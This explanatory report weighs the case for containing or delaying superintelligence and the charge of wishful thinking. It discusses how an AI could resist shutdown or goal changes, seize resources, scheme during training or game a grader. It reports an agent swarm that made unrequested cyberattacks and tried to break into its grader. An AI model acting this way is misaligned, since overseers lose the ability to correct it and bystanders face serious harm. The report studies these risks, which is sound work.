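# The case for containing or delaying superintelligence, and the charge of wishful thinking

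## The argument and its terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but several leading AI companies say they intend to. Researchers, politicians and some of the companies' own executives disagree about whether governments should let them, and how fast. Some hold that present knowledge gives no good reason to expect such a system to turn out well for humanity, that a bad outcome could be irreversible, and that development should therefore slow down or stop until the prospects improve. Some of their opponents expect superintelligence to go well, some think delay would do more harm than good, and some would welcome a delay but think it is unachievable.

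### What the words mean

Definitions of superintelligence differ. *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, reserves the word for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. *ASI existential risk*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), adds the ability to act in the physical world. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a campaign announcement (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar, requiring only that the AI can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The difference between these thresholds has more practical importance now that AI is passing human ability in domain after domain, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, observes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part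 2* (2026).

In official American usage, "superintelligence" now includes ordinary chatbots, whereas the researchers and campaigners in this dispute mean the hypothetical system. According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, President Trump ordered federal departments on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in their own language, though existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

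They also speak of what an AI system "aims at", meaning a result towards which its behaviour keeps steering. The term implies nothing about feelings. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps producing moves that lead towards a win whatever the opponent does. It never eases off out of fairness, and if something blocks one plan, it switches to another.

Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what people want or value, but people can want very different things. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. If the system complies, it is perfectly aligned with its user and puts everyone else in mortal danger. Nielsen concludes that the basic problem is the power such systems give people, whether or not a system escapes control. Most of the literature concentrates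 on systems whose aims match nobody's intentions, but a system that obeys a malicious user is part of the same concern.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A plague that killed half the world would not count if the survivors could rebuild, because the loss must be permanent. People living in comfort might still suffer an existential catastrophe if they had permanently lost any say over what happened to them. Nielsen uses "existential risk" loosely to include disasters that kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and points out that these can lead to an existential catastrophe in the strict sense through war, broken infrastructure or ecological collapse.

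The last basic term, "by default", refers to what happens if developers go on as they do now, without a new safety breakthrough or outside restraint. MIRI calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not step in to halt development, and its research leadership puts the probability in that case above 90%. This estimate is conditional, so a reader could accept it and still expect humanity to survive because they think governments will step in.

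### Where the argument comes from

The worry is much older than the technology. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a cleverer one, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process of AI systems helping to build more capable AI systems is now called recursive self-improvement. Good added that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) took up that condition, arguing that such a system would be hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released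 its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Later that year, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority but did not call for a halt. A new and stronger text that did call for one was launched on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

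That text is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is also one sentence long. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. The count on the Future of Life Institute's page later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, along with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

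The statement specifies neither who would judge whether scientists have reached a consensus nor how public support would be measured. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, said in the launch announcement that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause extinction. That reading is generous, since nobody could build superintelligence until both conditions were met, and they might never be met.

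### Containment, and three strengths of restraint

To contain something dangerous is to keep it within limits, and the word does double duty in this debate.

Containing a single AI system means confining a machine that already exists. Its operators run it on isolated computers, restrict its network access, monitor it and keep the means to switch it off. Whether this works is mostly an engineering question, and experience with present systems is not reassuring. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the most weight to a case in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that graded them.

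Containment of the technology means limiting what anyone may build. A company that confines its own system, even perfectly, does not stop a competitor from leaving its system unconfined. Limiting everyone is as much a political problem as a technical one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a detailed treaty proposal by members of MIRI's governance team, calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training and the more dangerous kinds of AI research, while letting people keep using current, safe applications. Much of the scheme concerns verification, since the parties would not trust one another.

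Proposals to limit the technology come in three main strengths:

- **Pacing** slows the improvement of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei, who favours it, says explicitly that it does not mean halting training or technical progress; companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.
- **A pause** is a temporary stop to the improvement of frontier systems, meaning the most capable ones at any given time. The 2023 letter asked for one.
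- **A prohibition** bans the building of superintelligence until stated conditions are met. The 2025 statement asks for this, with no date on which the ban would lapse.

The order reflects how firmly each policy holds back superintelligence, not how much of the industry it affects. A pause would stop all progress at the frontier, including progress that wouldn't lead to superintelligence. A prohibition could in principle leave most AI work alone, although the plan by Scher and colleagues shows that enforcing one may require limits on training well before the forbidden point. Writers also use the terms loosely. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Philip Hunt describes the 2025 statement as a demand for prohibition and, in the next sentence, as a call to pause work until its conditions are met.

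All three policies would delay superintelligence so that safety research, institutions and public decisions can catch up. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). "Capability restraint" is the ability to hold development back when that is necessary for safety, "safety progress" is the ability to develop new capabilities safely, and "risk evaluation" is the ability to tell how dangerous a given development is. Restraint doesn't make any system safer by itself, so its value depends on what happens to safety and risk evaluation in the meantime.

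In this report, "advocates of restraint" are people who want superintelligence paced, paused or prohibited. They disagree among themselves. Amodei wants pacing and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international deal (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). "Optimists" are people who expect superintelligence to turn out well if development continues roughly as it is.

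### The argument in five premises

Stripped to its structure, the case for restraint runs as follows.

1. If development continues, someone may build superintelligence.
2. There is no good reason to expect its aims to suit us by default.
3. If they do not suit us, the harm could be total and permanent.
4. Delay improves the odds of a good outcome by more than it costs.
5. Governments and companies can achieve delay or containment at an acceptable price.

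Therefore they should slow or contain the development of superintelligence.

Premise 2 is a weaker claim than it first appears. It is about missing reasons, so a person can accept it without predicting disaster. MIRI's 90% estimate is far higher than the argument requires. So is the "more than 50%" that MIRI quotes from Hinton, who on another occasion suggested a 10% chance of extinction within twenty years.

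Showing that superintelligence is dangerous doesn't by itself justify containing or delaying it, so the argument also needs premises 4 and 5. Premise 4 concerns the harm done by waiting, such as the deaths of patients because a cure arrives later than it might have. Premise 5 concerns the burdens of making everybody wait, such as inspections, enforcement and perhaps a lead lost to a rival state. Both the harm and the burdens vary with the policy. Slower releases at a few companies are far less burdensome and harmful than a worldwide ban, but also give less protection, so the same five premises may hold for slower releases and fail for a ban.

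### Where the critics get off

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects premise 1, at least for the companies now in the lead. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treats the supposed inevitability of superintelligence as a story that technology leaders tell to make themselves look indispensable. That may correctly describe who gains from the forecast, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is true.

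The case for premise 1 rests partly on precedent. MIRI notes that the Go program AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing of the game to far surpassing every human player, and that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Neither fact shows that the same will happen across all intellectual work. Amodei offers more direct evidence, reporting that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. As a chief executive, he has commercial reasons to describe his company's products as formidable, though he presents the observation as a reason to slow down. Since premise 1 says only that someone *may* build superintelligence, a critic has to show that the prospect is remote enough to ignore, which has become hard to do.

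Premise 2 is the one optimists deny. Ben Goertzel, who has worked for decades on AI of human-level generality, calls the thesis of Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). On this premise, Amodei is closer to the advocates of restraint than to Goertzel. He believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but an outcome that depends on unusually careful choices is not good by default.

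People who doubt premise 3 tend to doubt either those who assert it or the idea that the harm would come all at once. In the essay *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry grants that truly irreversible risks might deserve special caution, but distrusts blanket appeals to precaution because of their record with genetically modified crops and nuclear power, and asks whose expertise could settle a question about superintelligence. The objection Nielsen calls the sceptics' best is that societies deal with dangers as they appear, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol, and will catch this one while it is still small. Nielsen replies that this works only if capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

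Critics of premise 4 think waiting is the bigger risk. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy, a pseudonymous contributor to the online forum LessWrong, argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that a pause would stop, perhaps for good. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence is worse than running a moderate existential risk.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues against premise 5 that knowledge cannot be taken back once it has spread, and that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop it. Its example is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models. The company noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had caused the alarm. Amodei's objection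 to a pause applies to both premises. He argues that a pause would forgo great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

### One accusation, two beliefs

Wishful thinking is believing something because one wants it to be true, not because of the evidence. The two camps accuse each other of it, but about different beliefs.

The charge of wishful thinking can apply to two beliefs. One is that superintelligence will be kind, or at least harmless. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a complaint of this sort in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He says Amodei's essays open with AI's great potential and the assurance that all will be well if everyone does their job, and objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The other belief is that the world can hold superintelligence back. Goertzel means this belief when he analyses Amodei's call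 for a slowdown as a form of self-deception.

So within a few months, the same author was accused of wishful thinking from both directions. The first version of the charge concerns premise 2 and the second concerns premise 5, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other. A person could reject both beliefs and conclude that superintelligence will probably arrive, that it will probably not be kind, and that nobody will stop it.

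## Why a good outcome is not expected by default

Premise 2 of the case for restraint is that there is no good reason to expect a superintelligence's aims to suit us by default. Theorists worked out the standard argument between 2007 and 2012, before anyone had built a large language model. Its first claim is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The second is that most goals give a capable system reasons to gather resources and resist interference. The third is that a goal resembling ours may not help much, because human values have many parts and losing one can ruin the result. The conclusion is that few of the goals a superintelligence might have would leave room for people.

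### Intelligence and goals

The opening claim is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that, with minor exceptions, any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Searching for the best plan is the same sort of work whatever the plan is for, so a system could in principle apply enormous skill to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi forever.

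The thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal has minor exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might soon make itself so. A more natural objection is that a superintelligence would realize that a goal like counting sand is pointless. Bostrom answers with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. He may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Because the thesis concerns only planning skill, it could hold even if moral truths exist and a fully rational being would act on them.

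The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, not about what is likely. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice, least of all a goal that respects people. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible. The thesis therefore removes one reason to expect a good outcome, the idea that a superintelligence would be kind because it is intelligent, but leaves other reasons intact. Bostrom describes one of them, which he calls "predictability through design competence": if the designers of a superintelligence know how to give it a goal and make that goal stick, anyone who knows what they intend can predict what it will pursue. Most of the later argument over premise 2 is about whether developers have that competence.

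### Why different goals lead to similar conduct

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that giving an AI system harmless goals does not make it harmless. He expected sufficiently advanced AI of any design to have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. These were to improve itself, to protect its goals from alteration and itself from damage, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them because failing to do so would interfere with almost everything else they want. His term, instrumental convergence, is now the usual name for the idea that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to survive, gain resources and resist change.

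If a goal lies partly in the future, a system that is still running can help bring it about. Switching the system off usually lowers the chance of success, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death. If developers replace the goal, nothing will be working towards the old one any more, so a system that steers by the old goal has a reason to prevent the replacement. Better reasoning, better technology, and more energy and matter make most goals easier to reach. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the risks of AI, shows in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) how the need for resources creates conflict between goals that look compatible. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, everything could be a red cube, but they become rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy.

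Giving a system a modest goal may not make it safe. Bostrom imagines a system whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use further resources to check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the system will keep checking, and keep acquiring the means to check, as long as this uses up nothing it values and it sees nothing better to do. It could treat people both as threats to the project and as matter to use in it. MIRI makes the same point about developers who try to intervene. To a system that is moving a ball up a hill, a person who steps in to stop it is an obstacle, just as a wall would be.

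Bostrom's version of the thesis is more qualified than the popular ones. An agent might alter its own goals so that trading partners could trust it, or might do without knowledge that is too hard to obtain. An agent that faces equally strong rivals, or has no easy way to expand, may find that accumulating resources isn't worth the effort. The prediction of unlimited expansion applies to a superintelligence without serious opposition. He also grants that a system with an alien goal might behave well for as long as good behaviour served the goal. But that cooperation depends on circumstances. If a system that calculates pi came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from working with it, its conduct would change at once, without warning, even after years of good behaviour.

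### Fragile values

All of this matters mainly if a rough approximation to human values is not good enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail. He would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures and life stories we could not understand, but he fears a future empty of value, and he gives three examples of how leaving out one thing could produce it. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued our feelings but not the things they are about might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. And a mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to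 enjoy them, although Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this is possible. He claims that more than one such omission would, on its own, remove almost all the value from the future, but not that every omission would.

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, treats the value of a future as the product of many factors. A very low score on any one factor therefore makes the total low, however high the others are. A future of a hundred billion free and happy people could still lose most of its possible value if it mistreated digital minds or acted on a wrong theory of what makes a life go well.

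Suppose, using invented numbers, that human values have twenty features, that a good future needs all of them, and that training has a 0.9 chance of capturing each. If the chances are independent, the chance of capturing all twenty is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. Raising that to 0.9 would require a chance of about 0.995 for each feature. If a system instead learns the features together, because they are all aspects of one thing, such as an understanding of what people care about, it tends to get all of them or miss several at once, and the chance of getting all twenty can approach 0.9. If the features come in five independent bundles of four, and training has a 0.9 chance of capturing each bundle as a whole, the chance of getting all twenty is about 0.59.

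| How training captures the twenty features | Chance of capturing all of them |
|---|---|
| Each independently of the rest | 0.12 |
| In five independent bundles of four | 0.59 |
| All together | 0.90 |

The values are the same in every row. The low chance of success comes from assuming that features are captured independently, and from the number of features, which depends partly on how finely someone chooses to describe human values. If each feature has a 0.9 chance of being captured, the chance of capturing all forty is about 0.015 if they are captured independently and 0.9 if they are captured together. So the fragility of value makes failure likely for a process that acquires values piece by piece, like a programmer trying to write them all down, but it does not make failure likely by itself.

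A future that loses "most of the value" could still be wonderful for the people in it, because of how Forethought measures value. It counts the best future as more than twice as good as a lesser one if a 50% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the lesser one for certain. Forethought's examples are mostly of futures that humans spoil through their own moral mistakes, and this kind of fragility is a concern whoever shapes the future. Concluding that a future shaped by an AI system would have no room for people requires a further assumption, either that the system's aims give people no weight or that it pursues its own aims so hard that nothing is left over.

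### Eight purple whales

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain this conclusion with an analogy. *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the book's online supplement, imagines someone who predicts that in two hundred years the world will have exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Imaginative writers could fill one book with stories in which this happens and another with stories in which it doesn't, but it would be a mistake to weigh the two books against each other and settle on a middling probability. The prediction is too specific to come true unless the dominant forces in the world are trying to bring it about. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the same of a superintelligence that turns out well for people. There are many stories in which it does, but each requires the future to follow one narrow path when many others are open, and they call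 it "wishful thinking" to suppose that it will.

This is a sound warning against counting stories, but it has an obvious weakness as an argument about AI: thousands of people are trying to produce AI systems that are helpful and safe, whereas nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales. Narrow targets are not hard to hit when someone aims at them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are everywhere because engineers were looking for the shapes that fly. Natural selection also produced wings more than once, despite the vast number of genomes that do not produce them.

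The analogy allows for this, since it makes an exception for outcomes that the dominant forces are trying to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the exception does not help, because current methods give developers very little ability to choose what an AI steers towards, so their good intentions are not passed on to the system. Once a superintelligence exists, it is the dominant force, and the developers' hopes matter only to the extent that they have shaped it. Aircraft engineers could also learn from crashes, whereas MIRI argues that many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence will not show up in weaker systems, so developers will have to solve them on the first critical try.

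These are serious replies, but they are all claims about training and engineering, and the whale analogy provides no evidence about either. If developers can reliably instil the aims they choose, a good outcome is no more far-fetched than a working aeroplane, but if they can't, a good outcome is doubtful even without the analogy. The range of good outcomes may also be wider than the analogy suggests, since "exactly eight and all purple" describes one state of affairs, while Yudkowsky would welcome a huge variety of futures.

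### What counting can establish

The whale example relies on a counting argument: there are many more bad goals than good ones, so without some special reason a system will probably end up with a bad one. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024), published on the AI Optimists blog, is the best-known attack on this reasoning. Its immediate target is an argument about scheming, which means behaving well during training in order to pursue other ends later. On this argument, a system that honestly does what its developers want needs fairly specific goals to score well, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal, because almost any goal gives it a reason to behave well in training. There are therefore "more" schemers, so training will probably produce one.

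Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is known to be false. A network overfits when it matches its training examples but fails on new ones. There are vastly more ways to overfit than to learn the true pattern, because an overfitted network may do anything on examples it has not seen. Their example is a network that other researchers trained to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has about 430 million digits. The training set gave the answers to only 992 problems. Of all the functions that get those 992 right, the share that also get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. If counting functions were a good way to predict what a network learns, this one should have failed on new sums,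 but it learned to add.

Ordinary training avoids bad solutions even though networks can represent many of them. Belrose and Pope show this with an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on unseen examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on other data, and many of them lay close to the good network that ordinary training finds.

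On this diagnosis, the error lies in the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord (a straight line joining two points on a circle) is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle. If one joins two random points on the circumference, the probability is one third. If one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is one half. If one picks the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle, it is one quarter. All three methods treat the possibilities evenly, but they disagree because "random" has no meaning until someone specifies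 the process. Similarly, the proportion of goals that are bad depends on how one lays out the space of goals, and in any case training does not draw from that space at random. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the reasoning with the creationist argument that proteins cannot have evolved because so few of the possible ones work.

Defenders of counting have two replies, both made in the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay. One, credited there to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, is that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. A network's behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical settings, and far more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that a network will learn to add. Defenders believe this corrected count still predicts a bad outcome, because human values are complicated and the simplest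 goals would be useless or worse. Critics answer that once the count is weighted by simplicity, counting adds very little to the argument. The dispute is then about what training favours, which was Belrose and Pope's point.

The other reply is that the comparison with addition fails for a system that understands it is in training, which is the kind of system people worry about. A network that has learned the wrong rule for addition gives wrong answers, and training corrects it. But a system that knew it was in training could give the right answers whatever its goal was, so its answers would not show which goal it had. The commenter who makes this argument concedes that deception takes extra computation, since the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, and that counting provides "negligible" evidence where strategic deception of this kind is not a realistic possibility.

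Belrose and Pope would dispute even the assumption that such a system has a hidden goal. In their view, a goal ascribed to an AI is a summary of its behaviour, and the network has no separate compartment where an alien goal could sit while the behaviour stayed good. They imagine a hospital system that generates many surgical plans and picks the one least likely to end in a malpractice suit, as rated by a trained classifier, a program that sorts plans by their likely result. They argue that, however many plans it generates, the system will find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate, rather than plot to blackmail the management. This is a fair point against scheming, but the example also illustrates fragility, since a strong search guided by a slightly wrong standard has led to a plan under which no surgery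 is done. They also acknowledge that it is a major open question which of a system's learned patterns will prevail in situations unlike its training.

They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, but their argument doesn't support so low a figure. Refuting a bad reason to expect scheming does not show that scheming is rare; for that they rely on further claims about what training favours, which they sketch only briefly. Aims can also go wrong without scheming, as the hospital example shows. The 2026 post concludes more cautiously that counting gives some reason to be uncertain about what goals AI systems will develop, but no reason to be confident of doom. In the discussion below the post, its author notes that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could yield an animal as clever as a mouse would yield one with legs, yet evolution produces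 legs readily. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a selection process that produces the goal "don't kill us" as readily.

### Grace's gaps

Grace accepts for the sake of argument that a relentless optimiser with the wrong goal would be dangerous, and asks whether developers would build one. The argument from instrumental convergence works best for a utility maximiser, a system that ranks every possible outcome on a single scale and always takes the action with the highest expected score. No physical system does this perfectly, because the calculation is intractable. Real systems lie on a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, a thermostat that also opens the windows is further along, and one that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is near the far end. Grace suggests that "weak pseudo-agents", which make some result more likely without searching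 for new routes to it, could do a great deal of useful work. A household robot might run on an immense list of reflexes such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would tidy the house reliably without any tendency to acquire resources or become more single-minded.

Economic pressure does not clearly favour the dangerous end of the spectrum either. If maximisers tend to wreck whatever their instructions leave out, customers have a reason to avoid them, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means. Some theorists expect incoherent systems to make their own preferences consistent and so drift towards maximisation. Grace replies that this might not work. A system's preferences are circular if it prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas level with oranges, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. They would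 still be circular if it tried to fix them by ranking oranges level with pears.

MIRI answers that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. A large project in an unpredictable world keeps going wrong, and only a system that adapts its plans and returns to the target will finish it. A list of reflexes is not enough, because nobody can write down in advance the right reflex for every surprise. Events since 2022 partly support MIRI. Grace sketched a future in which most demand was for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about, but companies have instead put great effort into agents, including the OpenAI swarm whose unrequested cyberattacks Amodei describes. Persisting at a task is still some way short of ranking every outcome in the universe, however. An agent could work doggedly at a piece of software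 for a week and then have no tendency to do anything more. As Grace says, how goal-directed a system must be before it is dangerous is an empirical question, which the abstract argument does not settle.

The other gap Grace identifies concerns small errors. Human beings do not share one exact set of values, so "human values" covers a range. An AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than a future run by other people. The outcome depends on how far training misses and how large a miss is tolerable, and neither quantity is zero by definition. Grace also doubts that Yudkowsky's examples show the right kind of miss. Image generators that learned from photographs almost never leave out the nose, although human faces could be called fragile because a face without a nose is no longer normal. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, just as a person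 writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. A system that learned those values from large amounts of data would, in the terms of the worked example, learn the features together and make smaller errors of a different sort.

The comparison is a good one, but it has two limits. First, as Grace notes, if training produced a system that only pretended to have the intended values, its real values might be arbitrarily far from them. Second, people judge generated faces on ordinary samples, while a superintelligence pursuing a learned goal would look for the outcome that scored highest. A learned standard is most likely to differ from the real one in such extreme cases, as it did in the hospital.

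This second limit has less force if nobody asks the system to optimise the world. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), accepts that extreme optimisation for values that are not exactly right would produce a world of almost no value to humans. But he thinks developers need to get the values exactly right only for what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, one so trustworthy that people could let it run the future with no power to correct it. Carlsmith wants developers to build systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to go rogue. Such a system needs sound dispositions about its own actions, such as not deceiving its overseers, but it need not share our picture of the ideal future. Its inner workings could be quite alien, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough for practical use while making mistakes that no human would. Yudkowsky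 and Soares agree that this is the better target for now but expect the attempt to fail, because nearly any goal gives a system a reason to resist correction. Carlsmith is more hopeful, though he still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on AI systems turning down chances of power when they are smarter than humans and have strange motives.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) questions whether unintended goals would require much to satisfy. It argues that the likeliest ones are goals a developer could satisfy at almost no cost, such as wanting a grader to award a high score. A system that already has nearly everything it wants would gain little from a takeover. Bostrom's paperclip counter remains an objection, since a system that wants to be certain of its high score might want unlimited means of securing it. Whether real systems would pursue a small goal that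 far again depends on how close they come to being pure maximisers.

### No reason for hope, or a reason for fear

Premise 2 is only that we lack good reasons to be confident of a good outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that there is good reason to expect a bad one. The objection to counting arguments weakens this claim most, because if nobody knows how training selects among goals, nobody is entitled to say that it will almost certainly select a fatal one. But optimists can't justify their confidence without that knowledge either.

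The case for restraint can rest on the weaker claim that we have no good reason to expect success, provided the bad outcome is also likely enough to be worth preventing, given how bad it would be. Lacking a reason to expect success isn't alarming by itself. Nobody has a good reason to expect a tossed coin to land heads, and it rarely matters. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence don't establish how likely disaster is, but they describe how a capable system could harm people without malice, and neither depends on counting goals. Disaster is therefore a possibility with a known mechanism, not just something we can imagine. *Are you just pessimistic?* makes a similar concession to less convinced readers, arguing that even someone who thinks the chances are fifty-fifty has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response.

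Stricter policies need a higher risk of a bad outcome to justify them. Someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred might support slower releases and outside testing, but would need much more argument to support a worldwide prohibition. The claim that a bad outcome is likely therefore still matters to those who want the stricter policies.

To defeat premise 2 outright, an optimist needs a positive reason for confidence, and refuting the counting argument does not provide one. Belrose and Pope offer one. They say that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalising in the way people want, because otherwise it would not be commercially useful. If that bias held for systems far more capable than the people who train them, developers could reasonably expect a good outcome.

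## Whether greater intelligence would bring goodwill or cooperation

Belrose and Pope's reason for confidence depends on how developers train AI systems. Two other reasons, if sound, would apply to a superintelligence however it was built. One is that a better reasoner would find out what is right and do it. The other is that even a selfish superintelligence would gain more from trading with people under a shared system of law than from conquering them.

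### From knowing what is right to doing it

Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers notes that if Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, morality would rise along with intelligence in an intelligence explosion. David Hume held instead that reason shows an agent how to get what it wants but not what to want, and the orthogonality thesis follows his view.

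The hope that greater intelligence would make an AI behave well depends on three premises: that there are moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent system would find them, and that knowing them would move it to act on them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that this hope is reasonable only for someone confident in every premise behind it. It considers the case for moral truths too inconclusive to stake humanity's future on. Philosophers have debated moral realism, the view that such truths exist, for centuries without settling it.

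If there are moral truths, it is fairly plausible that a superintelligence would find them. People seem to have made moral discoveries, such as the wrongness of slavery, and a better reasoner might make more. But while physicists can test theories by experiment, the nearest thing to a test in ethics is whether thoughtful people agree after reflection. A system could therefore learn to predict people's moral judgments extremely well without discovering whether those judgments are true.

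The premise about motivation is the weakest. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers a superintelligence built to play Go. It grants that the system could work out the objection to killing everyone, but asks why it would care. To answer that, an optimist needs something like moral internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Internalism is disputed, since we can seemingly conceive of a person who knows that cruelty is wrong and doesn't care.

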